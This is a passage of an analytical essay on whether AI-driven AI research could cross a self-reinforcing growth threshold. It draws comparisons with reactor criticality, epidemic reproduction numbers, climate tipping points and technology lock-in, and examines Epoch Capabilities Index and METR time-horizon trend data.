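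One argument against a data shortage is that better algorithms let models learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this argument to the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that most algorithmic progress had this effect. But, as explained earlier, that study couldn't separate this effect from the effect of better text. A shortage would also affect some fields more than others. AI systems that optimise algorithms can generate new data by running and timing programs, whereas learning how a drug affects patients takes real patients and time.

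Cunningham and colleagues show how such unevenness can lead to a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when the parts AI can't improve become the obstacle. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only the second:

| Compute for the first process | Compute for the second process | Total | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
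| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 |

The first tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent, but the next raises it by only 9 per cent. An acceleration could sustain itself for a while and then end because gains shrink like this. It could also end because the process AI improves is already close to perfect, as in the kernel example in the first section.

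The authors expect AI to help most where people can check results cheaply, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, which requires expensive tests. After one spurt, growth would pick up again if AI learned to improve the first process as well, and several spurts in a row might look like steady acceleration to outside observers.

### A large speed-up below the threshold

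Progress can become much faster without sustaining an acceleration, as in the last section's example of a sudden jump in speed. Ord describes a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress.

The estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* include this kind of speed-up. The paper gives about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses at least ten. It assumes that full automation initially makes progress 2 to 32 times as fast and that compute stays constant. If software has contributed about half of recent progress, a year of software improving at six times its old pace would by itself produce three years of progress, even if progress never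 accelerated after the initial jump.

Progress could even slow down throughout the year and still be very fast. Take the last section's example in which efficiency grows threefold a year and p is 0.7, with a return to research of 0.5. Suppose that full automation makes research ten times as fast overnight:

| Year after automation | Growth in efficiency | Years of software progress at the old pace |
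|---|---|---|
| First | 129× | 4.4 |
| Second | 6.7× | 1.7 |
| Third | 3.3× | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 2.4× | 0.8 |

The first year brings more than four years' worth of software progress, although the return is well below 1. If software and compute have each contributed half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, the total is about 2.7 years of AI progress. By the fourth year, software is improving more slowly than before automation.

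The result depends mostly on the size of the initial jump. A twofold jump would bring 1.5 years of software progress in the first year, and a 32-fold jump would bring 7.4 years. The jump might be smaller than people expect if nearly automated research had already used up many of the easy improvements. A shortage of experimental compute would also limit the jump.

The speed-up need not fade if compute keeps growing, a point Forethought credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. After automation, growth in compute adds AI researchers, who improve the software, which lets the same chips run still more researchers. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that compute keeps growing and estimates how much automation would speed up software progress without an explosion.

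With a reproduction number (R) of 0.5, each improvement leads to half as much further improvement, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of twice the original improvement. The feedback multiplies the growth that additional compute would produce on its own by 1/(1 − R), which is 2 at R = 0.5 and 5 at R = 0.8. If compute alone would make efficiency grow threefold a year, feedback with R at 0.5 would eventually raise that to ninefold a year. Efficiency would keep growing at that rate as long as compute kept growing at its old rate, and would slow down if compute growth slowed.

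## Thresholds and reversal in reactors, epidemics and the climate

The reproduction number that Burtsev uses for AI research has close counterparts in reactor physics and epidemiology. In both fields, real systems have passed the threshold and people have brought them back below it. Some ecosystems, and perhaps parts of the climate, are harder to bring back because they stay in their new state after the original cause is gone.

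### The two thresholds of a nuclear reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is 1, the reactor's power stays constant, which is what operators normally want. Power grows exponentially when k is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

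Each neutron leaves k − 1 extra neutrons by the end of its life, so the growth rate is k − 1 divided by the neutron's lifetime. Physicists usually turn this fraction upside down and quote the reactor period, which is how long power takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7:

period = lifetime / (k − 1)

*Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics* (Nio, 2025), a lecture for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, gives an example with a neutron lifetime of 0.0001 seconds and a multiplication factor, k, of 1.001. The period is 0.1 seconds, so power grows by a factor of e^10 in one second, which would take a reactor from 1 megawatt to about 22,000 megawatts.

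Operators can control real reactors because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. These come from fragments of split nuclei that decay 13 seconds later on average, and they raise the average neutron lifetime from 0.0001 seconds to about 0.085. With k still at 1.001, the Brigham Young University lecture *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018) gives a period of 83 seconds, and Nio's more detailed calculation gives 69. After a quick initial rise of 18 per cent, power grows by only about 1.5 per cent a second.

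The delayed neutrons slow growth down only while the chain reaction needs them. At k = 1.001, the other neutrons, called prompt neutrons, would multiply by only 0.9945 per generation on their own (1.001 × 0.9935), so they can't sustain the reaction. Once k passes about 1.0065, they can. Physicists call this second threshold prompt criticality. Nio's simplified equations give these periods on either side of it, if k stays fixed:

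| k − 1 | Reactor period |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 70 seconds |
| 0.003 | 15 seconds |
| 0.005 | 4 seconds |
| 0.0065 (prompt criticality) | 0.45 seconds |
| 0.008 | 0.07 seconds |
| 0.010 | 0.03 seconds |

Operators reduce k by pushing neutron-absorbing control rods into the reactor. They have plenty of time to do this if the period is 70 seconds, but with a period of 0.07 seconds, power would grow more than a million-fold in one second, too fast for any rod to stop. According to *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for Canadian reactors, this kind of rise made the Chernobyl core explode.

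Even growth past the second threshold can reverse, although people are too slow to reverse it. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that operators of a research reactor called TRIGA deliberately push it past prompt criticality to produce short pulses of power. They can do this because k falls almost at once as the reactor's special fuel heats up, so the pulse ends by itself.

Slow steps also delay the decline. In one of BYU's exercises, power falls with a period of 80 seconds after all the control rods go in, so it takes about twelve minutes to reach a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

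AI research might also have a second threshold, because some improvements lead to further ones much sooner than others. Suppose that better software tools around a model lead to further improvements after a week, while changes to the model itself take six months. If each improvement leads to 0.3 further improvements by the fast route and 0.8 by the slow one, the reproduction number is 1.1, and the rate of improvement grows by about 30 per cent a year. If the fast route contributes 1.05 and the slow one 0.05, the reproduction number is still 1.1, but the rate of improvement grows about 22-fold a year.

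A reproduction number above 1 doesn't show how much time people have to respond, which depends on whether the feedback still needs slow steps, such as training a new model or waiting for staff to check results. Ord expects that an AI system rewriting only its own tools would soon run out of improvements, which is a reason to doubt that feedback without the slow steps could stay above 1 for long. But nobody has measured how much the fast and slow routes each contribute.

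### Predicting when the first reactor would sustain itself

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Enrico Fermi could predict days in advance, almost to the brick, when the first nuclear reactor would pass the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. His group built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite bricks and uranium in a pile. They had already built thirty smaller piles that couldn't sustain a reaction. Early estimates of the size they would need were too high, but measurements on the half-built pile corrected them.

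Such predictions are possible because a reactor below the threshold still multiplies neutrons. Uranium spontaneously releases a few neutrons, and each starts a short chain. If k is 0.9, the chain contains ten neutrons on average, including the first. At 0.99 it contains a hundred, and at 0.999 a thousand. The average is 1/(1 − k), which is also the multiplier for AI research when growing compute drives it and its reproduction number is below 1. Physicists measure how the neutron count rises as they add material, then extrapolate to the amount at which the count would become infinite.

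On 2 December, Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod in stages. After each stage, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. Before the final step he said the trace would "climb and continue to climb", and it did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) gives k as 1.0006 and the power as half a watt. With that k, Nio's equations imply that power doubled about every minute and a half, which left plenty of time to put the rods back. The group also had an automatic rod, an emergency rod on a rope, and three men standing by with a neutron-absorbing solution in case the rods failed.

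Researchers can't approach the AI threshold as Fermi approached his, by changing k slightly, holding it there and waiting for the count to settle. In AI research, the strength of the feedback changes while people are trying to measure it, and so do the supply of chips and the difficulty of finding ideas. If progress becomes twice as fast, the cause could be stronger feedback, more compute or both. Fermi could also test his predictions many times below the threshold, but AI researchers have only one history to test theirs against.

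### Bringing an epidemic below the threshold

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. When it is above 1, the number of new infections grows, and when it is below 1, the number shrinks. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a hundred infections lead to about 5,800 in the tenth generation. With 1.1 they lead to about 260, and with 0.9 to about 35.

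*Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* used case counts to estimate this number in 20 European countries in spring 2020. All except Sweden issued stay-at-home orders, which varied in strictness. In 15 of those 19 countries, the reproductive number was significantly above 1 before the order and then fell below 1, so self-sustaining growth turned into decline.

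This evidence shows more clearly that the growth was reversible than what reversed it. In Denmark and Germany, the estimated reproduction number was already below 1 before the order. In countries where the estimate fell below 1 very soon after the order, such as Austria and Switzerland, the true number might also have been below 1 beforehand, because the method smooths out sudden changes.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, raise a more general objection. The reproduction number falls even without intervention because, as people recover, fewer are left for the virus to infect. They argue that the model behind a well-known estimate by Flaxman and colleagues ignores this effect.

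The mechanism they describe is real, but it can't explain most of the fall in spring 2020. If a tenth of the population has become immune, the reproduction number falls by about a tenth, for example from 3 to 2.7. Antibody surveys that spring generally found that well under a tenth of a country's people had been infected. Voluntary caution, which Kuhbandner and Homburg also mention, is a more plausible alternative. People stayed at home before governments told them to, which could explain some of the early falls.

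A measure can slow an epidemic without reversing it. *Estimating the effect of social inequalities on the mitigation of COVID-19* finds that a partial lockdown in Santiago de Chile lowered the reproduction number but left it above 1. Only the full lockdown brought it below 1, although it reduced people's movements by relatively little more than the partial one had. A measure that isn't enough on its own can therefore still make a large difference by slowing growth and reducing how much a second measure has to achieve.

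Growth can also return when the measures end. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England’s roadmap out of lockdown* estimates that the reproduction number fell from 1.08 to 0.76 after the lockdown of January 2021. It then rose and fell as the government eased the rules, reaching 1.28 after the third step. The more infectious Delta variant was spreading by then, so the easing wasn't the only cause. The threshold for growth stayed at 1, and crossing it once didn't make it harder to cross back.

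Epidemiologists can quickly detect when an epidemic crosses the threshold because they can count infections and each generation takes only days. Even so, the English study found that the reproduction number changed about eight days after the rules did. If infections double every three days, they grow more than sixfold in eight days. In AI research, a generation can take months, and nobody can count improvements or trace which ones led to which.

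### When the way back is longer than the way there

A shallow lake can stay clear for years while farms add more and more phosphorus to it, then turn murky within a season or two. Plants on the lake bed hold the mud down while the water is clear, but in murky water they get too little light to grow, so the mud stays loose and the water stays murky. To make the lake clear again, people may have to reduce the phosphorus far below the level at which it turned murky.

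This is hysteresis, the persistence of a state after its cause has returned to the level at which the state first appeared. The usual mathematical example is

dx/dt = h + x − x³

where x is the state of the system, such as how murky the lake is, and h is the outside pressure on it. The term x reinforces any departure from zero, and −x³ keeps it from growing without limit. The units are arbitrary, so a negative h just means low pressure.

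With h at 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. It can also balance at x = 0, but the slightest disturbance will move it away. Suppose it starts at −1 and h rises slowly. The lower resting state drifts upwards until h reaches 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), where that state disappears and x jumps to about 1.15. If h then falls again, x stays in the upper resting state until h reaches −0.385.

| Pressure h | State while h is rising | State while h is falling |
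|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

When the pressure h is between −0.385 and 0.385, the state depends on the system's history as well as on h. Once the system has jumped at h = 0.4, lowering h to 0.2 doesn't reverse the jump, even though holding h at 0.2 from the start would have prevented it.

The equations for AI growth in the earlier sections don't produce hysteresis, because they have no second stable state that could hold the system in place. The feedback in AI growth isn't enough to show that it has hysteresis, since reactors and epidemics also have feedback and their thresholds are the same in both directions.

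Something like hysteresis could still arise because algorithmic gains last, so a limit on compute could become less effective the longer a government waits. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips to run enough AI researchers to replace its staff, and those AI researchers then find a way to run on a tenth as many chips. A limit of 50,000 chips would have prevented full automation if the government had imposed it at the start. Under the same limit imposed afterwards, the company could run five times as many AI researchers as it needed to replace its staff. To undo the automation, the government would have to set the limit below 10,000 chips. This doesn't show that research would keep accelerating, since the company might not have enough chips left for experiments.

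### Early-warning signals

A system with hysteresis can give some warning before it jumps. Near the threshold, the forces that return it to its resting state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), by Marten Scheffer, Jordi Bascompte and colleagues, made this effect widely known outside mathematics.

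Researchers can look for it without disturbing the system, because weather and other random influences already do. If recovery is slow, the effects of successive disturbances pile up, so the system varies more. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. For the equation above, with small random disturbances, the signals change as follows:

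| Pressure h | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, relative to h = 0 | Correlation between measurements half a time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.91 |

Most of the increase in variance comes near the threshold. When h is more than three quarters of the way from 0 to the threshold, the variance has only a little more than doubled. An observer needs many measurements to notice a change of that size, and by the time the increase is obvious, there may be little time left.

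Scheffer and colleagues collected examples of warning signals from ecosystems, past climates, epileptic seizures and financial markets. In climate records, autocorrelation had risen before several ancient abrupt changes. Such studies look back from a known transition, so they don't show how often the same signals appear without one. Scheffer and colleagues also warn that a large shock can push a system past a threshold without any slowing down beforehand, and that variance can rise simply because the disturbances have become larger.

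The best-known attempt to predict a date from the signals is *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, which Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published in 2023. The circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north and cold, deep water south. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, assumed that the circulation was heading at a steady rate towards a threshold like the one at h = 0.385, and calculated when it would get there. They estimated around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent interval of 2025 to 2095.

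That interval covers only statistical uncertainty, and it depends on all their assumptions being correct. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested those assumptions in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). When they used other temperature records as proxies for the circulation and other ways of filling gaps in the data, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. The older measurements are also sparser, and a change in how people measured sea temperatures can look like a change in variance.

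The method can't give a useful date for a collapse from the available data, even though researchers have studied the circulation for decades and understand its mechanism reasonably well. The signals may still be real, and a collapse would do great damage, so this criticism doesn't show that the circulation is safe.

The method has a more basic problem when applied to AI growth. There is no resting state around which to measure fluctuations, because capability and the compute behind it keep rising. A rise in variance could mean that companies are releasing more varied models, and any steady growth produces a high correlation between one year's capability and the next.

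Researchers could instead measure fluctuations around a trend. In Burtsev's model, a lead over the expected path fades more slowly as the reproduction number rises toward 1. With a half-year delay and a damping rate of 1 a year, the lead takes 1.8 years to halve if the reproduction number is 0.5 and about ten years if it is 0.9. Detecting the difference would take years of data during which nothing else changed the trend, but developers keep rapidly adding compute and introducing new methods.

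The theory also assumes that the outside pressure changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. Otherwise the system never settles enough for anyone to measure how it recovers. In AI, the pressure changes faster than a lead would fade in either of those examples. An absence of early-warning signals would therefore be very weak evidence that AI growth is far from a threshold.

### How long a system can stay past a threshold

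Crossing a threshold need not cause a jump if the pressure falls again soon enough. Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed this for the climate in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (2021). The outcome depends on how far and for how long the pressure exceeds the threshold, relative to how quickly the system responds. An ice sheet takes centuries to melt, so it might survive decades of excess warming. A monsoon or a rainforest can change much faster, so the warming would have to be reversed sooner.

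For example, suppose the system in the same equation rests at x = −1 with h at 0, and h then rises suddenly to 0.4, just above the threshold. The system starts moving but passes very slowly through the region where its resting state used to be. If h returns to 0 within about 17 units of time, x is still below 0 and goes back to −1. If h rises to 0.5 instead, it has to return within about 5 units. In either case, if h returns later, the system continues to the upper state even though h is back at 0.

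So the point of no return comes later than the threshold, and its date depends on what people do in the meantime. They also have to reduce the pressure well below the threshold. If h falls only to 0.38 in the example, the margin is much smaller, because the system can recover only when x is below about −0.52.

AI research could also pass its threshold and soon fall back below it, for example if chips ran short. After a successful overshoot, the climate returns to where it started, but AI developers would keep the algorithms they had found, so each overshoot would leave AI more capable than before. Even an acceleration that didn't last would matter if AI became capable enough during it.

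A slow start would help only if somebody noticed that the threshold had been crossed. An ice sheet's slow response gives governments time because they can measure global temperature and compare it with an estimated threshold. With AI, a slow start could keep people from noticing the crossing.

### Technologies that people can't easily abandon

Economists have studied a different kind of irreversibility, in which people get stuck with a technology because so many others already use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur modelled a series of buyers choosing between two technologies. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because more engineers know how to repair it.

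Suppose that half of the buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Every earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first, each buyer chooses the one they like better. But buyers arrive in random order, and if A gets more than 40 buyers ahead, its popularity outweighs the second group's preference for B. From then on everybody buys A, so its lead can only grow.

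In Arthur's model, the threshold is the size of one technology's lead over the other, not a property of either technology, and nobody can predict at the start which will win. Reversing the outcome costs more as the lead grows. When A is 100 buyers ahead, a subsidy of just over 6 would persuade the people who originally preferred B to buy it. When A is 1,000 ahead, the subsidy must be more than 96. If B would have improved more than A with the same number of users, everyone may end up with the worse technology.

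The economic historian Paul David offered the QWERTY keyboard as an example in 1985. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed it in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), finding that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was poor. The most favourable study came from the US Navy, where August Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, had been an expert on such questions. A more careful study for the US government in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use the Dvorak keyboard.

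Their later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), argues more broadly that if the gains from switching to a better technology exceed the costs, somebody can profit by organising the switch. The owner of the better technology can sell it cheaply at first, rent it out or pay for retraining. People should therefore rarely stay locked in for long to a technology that they know is worse and could profitably replace. They accept that early events can affect which technology people use, but not that the result is usually a mistake someone could have corrected.

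The objection is strong against careless examples, since a long-lasting technology may just be good enough. It is less convincing when the gains from switching are spread over millions of people who can't easily coordinate. Arthur's model shows that harmful lock-in is possible, but Liebowitz and Margolis show that each claimed case needs evidence that a better alternative existed and was worth the cost of switching.

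For AI, lock-in is more relevant to what developers build than to how fast they improve it. Firms design chips for Transformers, programmers write software for those chips, and researchers look for improvements that work with both. This makes it expensive to switch to a very different design, perhaps one that is easier to control. Lock-in doesn't stop anyone from building less of the current design. If investors withdrew, the industry could grow slowly while remaining locked in to Transformers.

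A slowdown could become more expensive as companies reorganise their work around AI and borrow against future revenue. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is less reassuring here, because it relies on somebody being able to profit from the change. The inventor of a better keyboard can keep some of the gains from selling it, but a company that slowed down alone would bear the cost itself and lose customers to its rivals, while everyone shared any gain in safety.

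## Looking for a threshold in trend data

The reproduction number of AI research is hard to measure, but the trend in AI progress might show indirectly whether growth has become self-reinforcing. In 1960, three researchers tried a similar approach with human population growth. They fitted a curve to past population estimates and calculated that, if the trend continued, the population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026.

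### Doomsday in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted the formula

population = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and K, k and t₀ are constants. The formula reaches infinity when t equals t₀. The best fit had k = 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population, and t₀ = 2026.87, which falls on Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke.

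The formula typically missed the estimates by only about 7 per cent. It also did fairly well on earlier data. The three researchers calculated that Napoleon could have used the evidence of his own time to predict the date to within 30 years. Their explanation was also reasonable: people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can overcome more of the obstacles to its own growth.

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates:

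| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | 1.0% |

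For decades the formula seemed to be working. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But the growth rate had already fallen below the formula's by about 1975, so anyone comparing growth rates instead of population sizes could have seen the failure some twenty years earlier.

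The curve up to 1958 contained no sign that families would soon have fewer children. Biological limits would have made the formula fail soon afterwards anyway. From 2007 it required population growth of more than 5 per cent a year, and birth rates reach only about 5 per cent, even before subtracting deaths.

The fit also determined the date less precisely than its margin of error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, points out that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a more sophisticated model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. It allowed for random shocks with lasting effects, and its median date for the singularity was 2047. He did not offer that date as a literal forecast.

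### How to test a curve

One test compares the growth rate with the size already reached. A rate that rises with size suggests that growth reinforces itself, while a falling rate suggests that growth is approaching a limit. Michael Kremer applied this test to population in his 1993 study, mentioned in the first section. He also compared separate regions, so his evidence didn't depend on a single curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had better technology by 1500, and they did, in that order. AI research doesn't allow this kind of comparison because laboratories constantly copy one another.

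Another test is to fit several kinds of curve to the early data and see which best predicts the later data. This works badly for S-shaped curves. The most common one, the logistic curve, is nearly exponential at first, and at a tenth of its limit the growth rate is only 10 per cent below its starting value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason not to fit a logistic curve to its own data, since tiny changes in the data would produce very different limits. So we can infer very little about how far away the limit is from the absence of a visible slowdown.

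If growth suddenly speeds up, two straight lines may fit the data better than one. But a person who picks the date of the bend by eye will find one in almost any noisy series. A fairer test has a program try every date, keep the best one and penalise the two-line fit for its extra parameters. A stricter version also generates thousands of artificial series without a break, searches each in the same way, and counts how often chance alone produces an equally large improvement in fit.

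### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The longest-running general measure of AI progress is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the *Rosetta Stone* paper described earlier. Each model gets a capability score C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected result is

share of the maximum score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

and a program chooses all the numbers together so that they match the known results as closely as possible. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a score of 130 would get 12 per cent, one with 140 would get 50 per cent and one with 150 would get 88 per cent. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

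The *Rosetta Stone* paper assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. If so, each point on the capability scale represents the same percentage increase in effective compute. A steady yearly gain in points then means exponential growth in effective compute, and growth towards a singularity would produce larger gains each year. The assumption matters because a steady trend would look like an acceleration on a scale that exaggerated the differences between high scores.

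### A break in 2024 and a steady rate since

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a break in the trend of scores from 17 models, each the best of its time, from December 2021 to December 2025. It tests 5,000 possible dates for the break and selects 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

The bent line fit the data better than a single straight line under each of two standard penalties for extra parameters. When Epoch's analysts randomly resampled the dataset 2,000 times, the bent line did better in 90 per cent of the samples under the more lenient penalty and in about 80 per cent under the stricter one. But the evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because both penalties treat the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, and searching 5,000 dates gives the bent line many chances to fit noise.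 The date is also very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1.

That analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, and a smooth curve might have fit the data just as well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which assumes a single break although real accelerations might be more gradual.

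Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

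After a one-off step, the rate of improvement should settle at its new level, whereas with self-sustaining acceleration above the threshold it should keep rising. So far the ECI looks more like a step. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

The thirteen record scores behind that line are too few to rule out a gentle acceleration. A straight line through the records from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 rises by 14.0 points a year, and a line through those from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by 16.7. The difference has a standard error of about 2, so it could easily be chance. The difference also depends on leaving out the time since the last record. No model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 by the end of August 2026, so the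 best score rose by only 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5.

Growth rates over shorter periods are almost useless. From GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, the record rose by 2 points a year. Over the next two records, it rose by 24 and then 32 points a year. If one model's score is too low by chance, growth looks slow before it and fast after it.

A steady rate of progress is also weaker evidence against feedback than it seems. Because ideas get harder to find, a laboratory that has started to progress faster needs its research effort to grow faster too, just to sustain that pace. Cotra (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If staff and compute grow only as quickly as before, the additional growth in research effort has to come from AI, and AI's contribution can increase for a long time while the trend stays straight.

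### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, the working time of a skilled person. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but, as the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* recalls, that was based on only six data points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) provided more evidence, using a larger set of tasks:

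| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days |

Another forum post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, picks out the middle rows, which cover the same period. Changing the tasks and the testing software raised the measured growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, although the models had not improved. Starting the period in 2024 instead of 2023 makes growth look faster still, but it leaves fewer models, so each one affects the result more.

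In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made some horizons too long, by up to 20 per cent for recent models. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The correction affects the trend less, because lowering the last value in a two-year series by 20 per cent would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to only about 93 days.

A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, is already at that limit. METR added no newer models to its public tracker over the summer. Even below the limit, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the other times are estimates. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. At one doubling every 89 days, a gap that large separates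 a model on the trend from one three and a half months ahead of it.

So METR's series becomes unreliable at the point where a continuing acceleration would be easiest to see. Even a clear hyperbola would be hard to interpret, because AI systems that became as reliable as skilled people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon but finite capabilities.

### How long a weak feedback could stay hidden

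An acceleration just above the threshold can start very slowly, as Burtsev's model showed. The ECI gives an idea of how long it might take to notice one.

Suppose the index initially rises by 15 points a year, and feedback adds 0.15 points a year (1 per cent of 15) to that rate for every point gained. After t years the index has risen by 100 × (e^(0.15t) − 1) points. In a second version, each point gained raises the current rate by 1 per cent, so the formula reaches infinity after 6.7 years.

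| Years | Points gained, steady rate | Points gained, rate rises by 0.15 per point | Points gained, rate compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 35.0 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 45 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 60 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

After a year, feedback has put the index only about 1 point ahead. Epoch's revisions alone can move a score by that much. Between the two editions used above, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and o3-pro from 148.8 to 147.5. After two years the lead is 5 points, which could still be normal scatter for a single model. Epoch's 90 per cent range for a new record on 1 January 2027 extends more than 6 points above the trend, even though that date is less than seven months after the last record in the data.

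Several models together provide better evidence than one. Records have come about seven or eight times a year, with a scatter of a little over 1 point around the trend. The average rate over the first two years would be about 17.5 points a year, which is about three standard errors above the old rate if records continue with that frequency and scatter. Researchers could probably tell by then that progress had sped up, if they knew which date to measure from. They could not yet tell whether the rate was still rising, because the upward bend in the curve would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. After three years, it would be nearly 4 standard errors from zero.

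These figures are optimistic, since they hold only if the errors are independent and nothing else changes. They also show that we could not use the curve to answer the question about singularities soon enough, because after two years the two versions of the feedback differ by less than a point, although only the second reaches infinity.

### Models the public has not seen

Public data also miss the newest models, which companies use internally before they release them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had access to the scores of three such models. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

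In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. He thinks the internal models rule out this reading.

In the public scores, the size of the speed-up depends on the choice of dates. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic had released nothing better by the end of August, and if the second period runs until then, the rate falls to 17 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast as in the first period. Some of the later gain was also catching up with competitors, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, whereas Claude Fable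 5 held the record.

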